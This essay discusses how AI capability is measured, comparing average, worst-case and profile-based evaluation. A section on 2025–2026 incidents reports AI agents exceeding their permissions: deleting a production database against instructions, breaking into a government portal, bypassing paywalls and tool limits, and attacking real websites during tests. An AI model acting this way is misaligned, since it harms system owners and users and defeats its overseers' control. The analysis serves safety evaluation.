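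This works only if the testers know about the fatal conversation. Testers who ran 600 conversations would miss a one-in-10,000 failure 94% of the time, and would then report an average gain of $50. Estimating the average harm well would take tens of thousands of conversations or a deliberate search for failures, and such a search would no longer test ordinary use.

Averages are poor early warnings for a similar reason. A system that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts has almost the same average as one that can't do the task at all. Repeated measurements would show the rate rising, but perhaps only after a determined attacker had found a way to make the system succeed. Someone who wants advance notice of a danger should look at the best results testers can draw out, and a defender of typical performance has little reason to deny this.

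### Does a low score measure the model or the user?

The most serious objection is that a low typical result may not reflect the model's ability at all, just as a doctor's knowledge can't be fairly judged by cases where patients hide their symptoms. GPT-4o named a relevant condition almost every time it received a full description, so it could do that part of the task. Its users failed because they left out information or passed over good suggestions.

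A later experiment supports part of this. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini, each with different instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, these four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. The user-led version's lower accuracy was therefore partly due to its instructions and was not the limit of what Gemini could do.

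The counterargument is that diagnosis includes asking the right questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the tidy case in a benchmark. A doctor closes this gap by interviewing the patient, but a benchmark that starts from the tidy case doesn't test whether a model can do the same. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models in the Oxford trial had enough knowledge to ask the right questions, but that their training had not given them the aim of asking. On this view, a model that fails to ask about a symptom the patient left out has done its job badly.

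That answers the complaint about missing information better than the complaint about ignored advice. In the Oxford trial, a relevant condition appeared in about 95% of cases in the direct test, 69% in the conversations, and about a third in the participants' final answers. Better questions could prevent much of the first drop, but the second, larger drop depends on whether people recognise and accept a correct suggestion. Breda and colleagues scored the symptom checker's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, so their experiment doesn't show whether better instructions would reduce the second drop.

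The objection narrows the case for typical performance but doesn't defeat it. A low average doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a change of instructions may be enough to raise the score. But a health service deciding in 2024 whether to offer GPT-4o to the public would have needed to know how well it worked with its default behaviour and untrained users. The 94.9% figure would have been misleading for that decision. The relevant result was the comparison with the control group, in which people did no better with the chatbot than without it.

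## The case for judging by the worst failures

People judge AI systems by their worst failures for two reasons, safety and understanding. If a single error can do great harm, users need to know how often such errors happen and how bad they are, which a good average doesn't show. And if a system makes a mistake that no competent person would make, its correct answers may have come from something other than the ability they seemed to show. Either reason can apply without the other, since safety would still matter for a system that understood its work perfectly, and a chatbot that could never hurt anyone could still make mistakes that cast doubt on its understanding.

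### When one error outweighs thousands of successes

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of nonstop flight to log that many hours. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give this target as an example of how safety engineers treat rare failures. Aviation regulators sort failures into tiers by severity and assign each tier an explicit probability, requiring worse failures to be rarer.

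Engineers multiply the probability of a failure by its severity because neither number alone measures the risk. Suppose one agent makes a mistake that costs $20 in every 100 tasks, while another makes a mistake only once in every 100,000 tasks but wipes out a database worth $5 million when it does. The second agent is right 99.999% of the time, compared with 99% for the first, yet it loses an average of $50 per task, 250 times the first agent's 20 cents.

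This product is an average, so a defender of typical performance could accept it, as with the medical chatbot that occasionally gives fatal advice. But an average loss is a poor guide for someone who can't survive the worst outcome. A company that gives the second agent 10,000 tasks has a nearly 10% chance of losing its database. If that would bankrupt the company, it will want a limit on the probability itself, like the aviation target, however much the agent earns on the other tasks.

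Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise get a high overall mark.

The product also depends on the scale of severity. Rabanser and colleagues count a minor violation as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, so an agent that commits minor violations on 40% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.9, as one that commits severe violations on 10%. This treats a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, but deleting a company's records may be thousands of times as bad as a trivial slip.

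It is also hard to show that an AI agent meets a strict target. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand flawless runs would rule out a failure rate above about three in 10,000. Confirming the aviation target this way would take three billion hours of flying without a catastrophe. Engineers instead calculate a system's risk from its design. US regulators model thousands of ways in which a nuclear reactor could fail, and they require flight-critical software to run deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same result. Nobody can yet calculate risk this way for a language model that draws its tokens at random.

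### Marcus and Davis's argument from failure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis are the best-known advocates of the argument about understanding. In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, had completed absurdly. In one, GPT-2 gave five as the total of two trophies plus another trophy. Marcus described GPT-2 as a huge experiment in John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and wrote that despite its data and computing power, its knowledge was "superficial and unreliable". Later that year, Marcus and Davis wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 was fluent but misunderstood the world so often that "you can never really trust what it says."

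Marcus and Davis argue that someone with a working model of the world, who knows that objects stay where people leave them and that dead animals stay dead, would not give such answers. They infer that the system has no such model, so its correct answers must come from patterns in how people use words. On their view, these patterns will produce wrong answers when a question differs enough from the training text, so even a long list of correct answers is weak evidence that the system can reason about the world.

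In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander replied, in *My Bet*, that failures of this kind don't last. Alexander gave the old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, along with similar questions in case OpenAI had fixed the published ones by hand. The newer model got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, and scored 4.5 out of six on those that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander argued that Marcus's examples couldn't reveal a permanent defect if the next model of the same kind no longer failed most of them, but didn't claim that this proved Marcus wrong.

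Marcus reports in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that Davis found a flaw in this test. Alexander had retried only the failures, so he couldn't detect any questions that the newer model had started to get wrong. The flaw is serious for a system whose answers vary by chance. A model that has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly will fail about half of them in a first round, then get about half of those right in a second round without having changed. When Davis tried the full set of questions from the 2020 article, the improvement was much smaller and some answers had become worse.

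Marcus conceded that the two critics' evidence was also thin. OpenAI had never given them proper access to GPT-3, so they had tested about 150 examples through someone else's account. They had tested 14 on DALL-E 2, an image generator. Marcus wrote that this evidence could support no more than a good hunch, and that any particular example might not hold up. He thought it mattered more whether people would keep finding failures of the same general kind.

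Marcus therefore offered a bet that a day of unrestricted access to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would be enough for Marcus and Davis to find many failures in reasoning about time, causes and physical objects. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, expecting them to succeed. Both thought GPT-4 would fail in these ways, but they disagreed about what the failures would show. Marcus thought they came from the lack of a model of the world, which more text would not supply. Alexander thought that enough pattern-matching might become a model of the world, in which case a system could have one to some degree and still make silly mistakes. Alexander put the chance of this at close to 50% and objected mainly to Marcus's certainty that it was false.

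Marcus also treated the two arguments as one, writing that these systems were not "stable or trustworthy" because they lacked understanding. The connection is weaker than he suggested. A thermostat is very reliable without understanding anything, and a tired surgeon who understands an operation may still make a fatal mistake. Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat reliability as separate from ability, since a system with modest abilities can be highly reliable within its limits.

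### How the argument has fared

Alexander had made a different bet in 2022, with a commenter called Vitor, about whether image generators would learn to combine the parts of a scene as the prompt described. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought solving this would require a real model of the world. They agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least three prompts had one image correct in every detail.

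In June 2022, the best image generator got none of the five prompts right. Independent graders credited Google's Imagen with one in September 2022 and DALL-E 3 with two in January 2024. Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five right on the first try on 1 June 2025. Alexander also reported that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt, which added a newspaper headline, a basketball and a raven to the fox.

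In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered the skill. In less than an hour, he found half a dozen scenes that GPT-4o drew wrongly, including one it got wrong four times in a row. The bet required one correct image in ten, which is a best-case standard, whereas Marcus was looking for worst cases, so he and Alexander could both be right about the same model. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

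Marcus added that developers might have trained their models on the published prompts, and that many different mechanisms can produce the same answer, so a single output is weak evidence of which one the model used. This second point applies to failures as much as to successes, because an absurd answer can come from a missing model of the world, but also from a misread question or chance in sampling.

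The argument was a worse guide to what AI would achieve. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus (2025), writing with Davis, called this "awfully impressive" but dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

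Marcus and Davis could answer that they were criticizing large language models trained on more and more text, and that later systems are of a different kind. They suspected this of OpenAI's Olympiad system, whose proofs read like terse notes rather than the smooth prose of earlier models. That answer may save their claim about one way of building AI, but it doesn't justify using absurd failures to predict what AI systems will be unable to do, because developers were free to change the method. Their narrower claim that success on a published set of prompts doesn't establish a general ability has held up best.

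### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

When an AI agent does damage, it may have lacked ability, lacked restraint or been given a badly defined task. An agent lacks ability if it can't do the job properly even when it tries. It lacks restraint if it does something it could and should have left alone. The difference matters because a more capable successor should make fewer errors of ability but could do more harm if it is equally unrestrained. A New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice seems to have lacked the ability to explain the law correctly. Most of the serious incidents of 2025 and 2026 were not failures of ability.

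In 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues list this alongside a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. Deleting a database takes little skill, and the instruction was clear, so the main fault was a lack of restraint. Replit's assistant could also have lost track of its instructions during a long job. It had permission to delete live data, and a stricter setup would have prevented the loss whatever the assistant did.

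The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a clearer case. OpenAI researchers had asked an agent to look into spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

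*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal held non-sensitive information. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. The harm was therefore small, but an intruder who can run commands on a government server could do much more. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

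The agent lacked restraint, and OpenAI had run it without the safeguards its public models usually have. It clearly had ability, since it got into a server that was meant to keep it out. The task had no obvious flaw either, because a researcher who can't get some figures would normally report that they are unavailable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

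- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

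Exploiting the flaw, getting past the paywall and escaping the tool's limits all took some skill and point to a lack of restraint. The form is harder to classify, because an agent told to fill in a form on a live website, but not whether to send it, could reasonably misjudge what the tester wants. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. But it doesn't rely on better wording as its defence, because ordinary users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

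Correcting a badly set task and rerunning it can show how much of a failure was due to the task. Anthropic did something like this after an earlier, more serious group of incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

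The false instructions only partly explain these cases. A model that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to hold back, but when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, its Claude Mythos 5 model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. The models did show some restraint, as they never strayed from the exercises and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. But the Medicare agent, which belonged to another company, broke into a server during ordinary research.

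### Replies to the two arguments

Alexander replied to Marcus that people also make absurd mistakes. Alexander gave a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used, and the child scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. If these were the 15 questions from Alexander's first post, the gap was only one and a half questions. Adults make similar mistakes when they are dreaming or not concentrating, yet nobody concludes that adults have no model of the world.

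This reply weakens the argument about understanding, which infers a missing ability from one absurd answer. Marcus could respond that an adult who pays attention will usually correct the mistake. Testers can check whether a model's mistakes also disappear when it has more time or a clearer question. The reply does not weaken the safety argument, because people's foolish errors can be dangerous too. Airlines give pilots checklists and a second pilot to guard against them.

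A different objection is that someone who searches long enough will always find a worst case. A model that samples from its full range of tokens has some tiny chance of writing anything, including a command to delete every file, as does UNIFORM, the program that picks every token at random. All such models are equally bad if they are judged by the worst thing they could conceivably do.

For Marcus and Davis's argument, this means that the existence of an absurd failure proves little, and that the effort needed to find one matters more. Marcus took effort into account in his own predictions. He said that failures would turn up within a day or be easy to find, and he expected that breaking GPT-4 might take a prompt of three paragraphs where one had been enough before. The safety argument still holds if its defenders replace "the worst case" with a measurable quantity, which would be the rate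 of serious failures in ordinary use and the time and money an attacker would need where someone is trying to cause harm.

The remaining reply is that a system can be unsafe because it is capable. A weaker agent would have failed to break into the Medicare portal and done no damage. This strengthens the safety argument against releasing a system, but it means that harm can't be treated as a sign of low ability. Nor can Marcus and Davis cite a break-in that required skill as evidence that the skill was an illusion.

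Whether such an incident counts against an agent's capability depends on how the task is described. If the task was to obtain figures on medical spending by any means, breaking into the portal was one way to do it. If the agent had to obtain them lawfully, the break-in was a failure, even if every figure was correct. Most employers would intend the lawful version, but a benchmark that checks only the final answer measures whether the agent can get the figures by any means.

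## The case for a profile in place of a single standard

After AI companies announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating AI capability as "a singular quantity". In a thread reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), he argued that measured capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what resources and help a system gets and how people report its results.

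Tao explained this with a human team. Each country enters six students, who work alone with pen and paper on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Their team leader, often a professional mathematician, takes no part in the exam. Tao then imagined different rules. The leader might allow several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, provide textbooks, algebra software and the internet, let the six students work together, or steer them away from dead ends. The leader might also submit only the best of the six solutions to each problem, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have produced every solution, but a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these changes.

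How well these students do on olympiad problems depends on the rules they work under, and a single score leaves the rules out. People who favour a profile would report results under several sets of rules and for several kinds of task, with some measure of how consistent the results were.

The AI results had the same difficulty. Google said that it gave its system good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about olympiad questions, and that the system explored several solutions in parallel. OpenAI said that its system kept to the students' time limits and used no tools. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl reports that the olympiad's president could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used. She adds that five commercial models tried the same problems in a parallel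 contest and none produced a completely correct solution. AI results that month therefore ranged from a gold medal to no completely correct solutions, depending on the system and the setup.

In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Tao's points but thought they barely changed the conclusion. He argued that almost any high-school student would still score zero with most of those advantages, so the rules matter mainly for comparing systems that are already very good. This is a fair reply to anyone who used Tao's argument to dismiss the results. It also relies on a crude profile, since it compares students' scores under many sets of rules, nearly all of which would leave them close to zero.

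### Capability as a hidden quantity

Psychological testing offers another argument for profiles, which applies even when everyone agrees on the rules. Psychologists treat an ability as a hidden quantity that they infer from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that AI testers do the same without admitting it. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is and how it appears in test results.

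The theory behind an ordinary average is that each result equals the system's true performance plus random error, and that the errors cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson argue that this is wrong for language models, because the wording of a question can push results consistently in one direction. A benchmark with only one wording of each question can't separate the effect of the wording from true performance. A score of 60% could come from a system whose true performance is 60%, or from one whose true performance is 70% but which scores ten points lower because of the wording.

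To separate them, Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models many rewordings of the questions in eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. In a task about rhyming words, the original wording made one model look worse than it was and two others look better.

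Averages also treat every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, drops that assumption and gives each question a difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a system has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the system's ability. A system with an ability of 2 correctly answers 88% of questions at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 4.

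Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system's ability is 0 or 2.

| Difficulty of the question | Chance of success if ability is 0 | Chance of success if ability is 2 | How many times likelier failure is at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 1.1 |

A failure on the easiest question is good evidence for the lower ability, because the stronger system would seldom fail it. A failure on the hardest provides almost no evidence either way, because both systems would probably fail. Success on the hardest question is good evidence for the higher ability, because it is 6.6 times more likely at ability 2 than at ability 0. Success on the easiest is only 1.8 times more likely, so it is weaker evidence.

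The International Mathematical Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 olympiad had five easy or medium problems and one that Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated "brutal". The systems from OpenAI and Google solved the first five and missed the sixth. Taken at face value, these results put their ability somewhere in the wide range between medium and brutal. A hard but less extreme problem could have narrowed that range.

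These inferences depend on the theory too. The Rasch model makes no allowance for careless slips, so under it a failure on a very easy question is strong evidence of low ability. On a question of difficulty 0, a system with an ability of 2 is 48 times more likely to fail than one with an ability of 6. If every system also slips on 5% of the questions it would otherwise get right, the ratio falls to about three. Marcus and Alexander's dispute over absurd mistakes was partly about how often capable systems slip.

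### When failures do not follow difficulty

When systems answer the same questions, the Rasch model's estimate of their ability depends only on how many they get right. A system that solves a question of difficulty 0 and fails one of difficulty 4 therefore gets the same estimate, 2, as a system that does the reverse. But the model also implies that the second pattern is about 55 times less likely than the first, whatever the system's ability.

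One reversal like this could be luck. If a system produces dozens of them, a single ability score doesn't describe it well. The difficulty ratings may be wrong for that kind of system, or something irrelevant, such as the answer format, may be causing the failures. The questions may also draw on different abilities. A system with poor knowledge of medicine but excellent logic could fail an easy question about a common drug and solve a hard puzzle that needs no outside knowledge. In that case, the tester should replace the single score with a profile that estimates knowledge and logic separately.

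### The ADeLe study

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built such profiles for 15 language models. They rated each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, and their levels roughly match elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

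The last two scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. One is how unusual the question is, because a system may have memorised the answer to a common one. The other is how much the question contains. Ten simple sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but they don't require better arithmetic.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. The rated set is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The researchers then gave the questions to models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, whose scores ranged from 10% to 84% correct. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on every other scale.

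A model's ability score depends much less than its average does on which questions a test includes. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability score of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and averaged 62% on the questions that tested it. Zhou and colleagues calculate that filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would have lowered the average to below 40% but left the ability score at 4.3.

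A 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues illustrates how to use a profile. If a system's four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail, because its second ability is below what the task demands. Comparing averages would suggest that it will succeed, since the system's mean ability is 2.25 and the task's mean demand is 1.25.

Profiles can also explain results that seem to conflict. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although people use all four benchmarks to test reasoning. The highest and lowest scores could lead people to opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason. In its profile, the model's three reasoning abilities are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands no more than 2 on any of those scales, while OlymMATH Hard demands around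 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more scientific knowledge, which is why the model did slightly worse on it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict results. For each model, they trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success on a question from the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The programs averaged 0.84 on tasks like those in their training data, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and the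 gap was larger on new benchmarks.

A model's average score can't predict which questions the model will get right, because it gives every question the same chance of success. But the programs learned from each model's full record of successes and failures, not from its 18 abilities, so these results support the scales more directly than they support the short profile. On a new benchmark, given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the programs give the failed question the higher chance of success about a quarter of the time.

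The study has other limits. The 15 models are old, the questions are text only, and few questions reach level 5, so the highest abilities are extrapolations. Each model also had essentially one setup, so the profiles don't show the variation that concerned Tao. Ability here means a 50% success rate, so a buyer who needs 95% has to look at easier tasks, about three units below the system's ability in the Rasch model.

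### An uneven profile from late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an overall score called the Intelligence Index. In November, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also came second for the share of factual questions it answered correctly, but when it couldn't answer correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining. In October, the company had put this rate at 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored only about two points lower on the index.

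That difference is large for a user. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly and guess at these two rates on the other 40. The first gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of all the answers the user receives. The second gives about four, or 7%.

The overall score barely reflects this because Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding guesses a weight of only 5%. If the index is a plain weighted average, cutting the guessing rate from 59% to 11% would add 2.4 points.

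The guessing rate would mislead on its own as well. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero but be useless. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate at 1%, while much larger models led on accuracy. Changes in the rate over time can also mislead. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, but it revised the questions before testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rise to 59% doesn't prove that the newer model guesses more.

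*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another kind of unevenness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz concludes that the model is very useful to people who can arrange the work so that this weakness doesn't matter. This is one commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but it is more useful to a prospective user than the model's overall rank.

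### Objections to profiles

A buyer can use a profile to choose a product, and a regulator can use one to allow or forbid a release, once somebody states what the job requires. This answers the objection that a profile gives numbers but no verdict. For example, a hospital could set a minimum accuracy and a maximum guessing rate for a system that answers questions about drugs, and reject any model that fails either requirement. If one model is at least as good as another on every measure, nobody needs to decide which measures matter most.

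In other cases the verdict depends on priorities, and a single score hides whose priorities it reflects. The factual test has its own combined score, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* describes as rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and ignoring refusals. It would give the two imaginary models about 36 and 56. The score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, which may suit a quiz but not a question about a drug dose.

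The complaint is stronger when people publish a profile without saying what would count as good enough. Readers can then quote whichever number suits them, which is the problem profiles were supposed to solve. Buyers and regulators can prevent this by setting their requirements before they see the results.

Human ideas of difficulty may also not fit AI. Zhou and colleagues based their levels on people, using the rule of thumb that about ten times fewer people can solve a question at each successive level. An AI system might find some questions easier or harder than their levels suggest. The evidence is fairly reassuring, because the models' success rates fell steadily as the rated demands rose, and the ratings predicted results on unseen tasks. The predictions were weaker on new benchmarks, which suggests that the ratings missed something, although Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to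 gaps in the range of questions.

Testers could instead work out difficulty from AI systems' own results, as item response theory normally does. Those difficulty ratings fit the systems tested but can change whenever testers add new systems. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies, published months apart, that applied the same statistical method to representative samples of language models and found different underlying abilities. Ratings based on people are more stable, but testers need to keep checking them against new systems.

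The objection that the scales have no natural unit is harder to answer. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the Rasch model changes none of its predictions, so its zero point is arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues want their scales to have a true zero, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But by their rule of thumb, a thousand times fewer people could solve a level 6 question than a level 3 question, and there is no way to tell from the data whether "twice" or "a thousand times" is the better description.

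Many uses of a profile don't require a defined unit of ability. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale by which ones scratch which. Corundum is 9 and diamond is 10. Diamond is several times harder, but the ranking is enough to predict that it will scratch corundum. A profile can likewise be used to predict which tasks a system will probably complete. Neither a profile nor a single score can support claims about how fast AI is improving. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, which is evidence that it is better at those tests, but not that the improvement was as large as an earlier model's five-point gain.

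## How much results change with prompts, tools, computing time and training

The choice between judging a system by its best or its typical scores matters more when elicitation changes those scores a lot. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the size of the effect depended on what testers changed. Rewording a question now barely changes leading models' average scores, while a larger computing budget can multiply the length of the tasks they complete.

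### Wording, answer format and worked examples

A language model's probability for each token depends on all the text before it, so two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. The effect was once very large. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and 45 percentage points higher with its best.

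Some of this sensitivity came from the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions for each of six benchmarks. The usual grading program for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, without reading a written answer. Graded this way, Gemma 2, a small model from Google, scored from 25% to 90% across the prompts on a set of school science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model graded the written answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

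Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of the hardest science questions, at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was right. Individual answers can therefore change even when the average stays steady, and someone who asks a single question may get a wrong answer because of how they worded it.

Untidy prompts lower benchmark scores more than reworded ones. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks and irrelevant phrases to benchmark questions, and also paraphrased the questions. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst change to individual words, such as a typo, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5's score fell by 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively, but the researchers ran it with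 minimal reasoning, which probably made it more fragile. Picking the worst variant from single runs also slightly exaggerates the losses.

Bad prompts lowered the models' scores, but the same data contain little sign that the models had ability the original prompts failed to elicit. Averaged over the kinds of prompt change, the best variant improved on the original prompt by less than half a point for either model.

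Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku used three very different prompts. One contained only the question, one added detailed instructions for an expert tutor, and one called for a single letter in reply. No model's score varied by more than 1.5 points across the prompts. Six of the models scored above 93%, which left little room for a better prompt to help, but the two smallest scored around 60% and their scores were almost as steady.

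One of those small models had scored between 53% and 70% on a shorter test of 77 questions. Ku found no such difference on the longer test, so the large difference on the shorter one was probably due to chance. Testers who try many prompts and report the best one also risk reporting a chance result, so they should choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its score on another.

A search can also be unfair if it is applied only to the correct answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a method that rewrites each multiple-choice option in several ways and uses the version to which the model gives the highest probability. Rewriting only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points without making the models more knowledgeable, because the wrong options were not reworded in the same way.

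Testers can also include a few example questions with answers in the prompt. These show the model what sort of answer to give without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Examples probably help recent models less than they helped GPT-3, because recent models have been trained extensively to follow instructions. The recent evidence is mainly about consistency. Romanou and colleagues found that untidy prompts changed the ranking of six open models less when the prompts included examples, although stray characters still cut performance by 27% in one case.

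### Scaffolds and tools

A scaffold can let a model do things that no prompt wording would allow, such as running a program, reading the error message and trying again. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them in several attempts.

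*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more controlled comparison with newer models. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model act, look at the result and act again. The second has the model write a full plan before it starts, and the third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress.

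The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, or by 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. It changed GPT-5.5's score by only four points on the easier questions and six on the harder ones.

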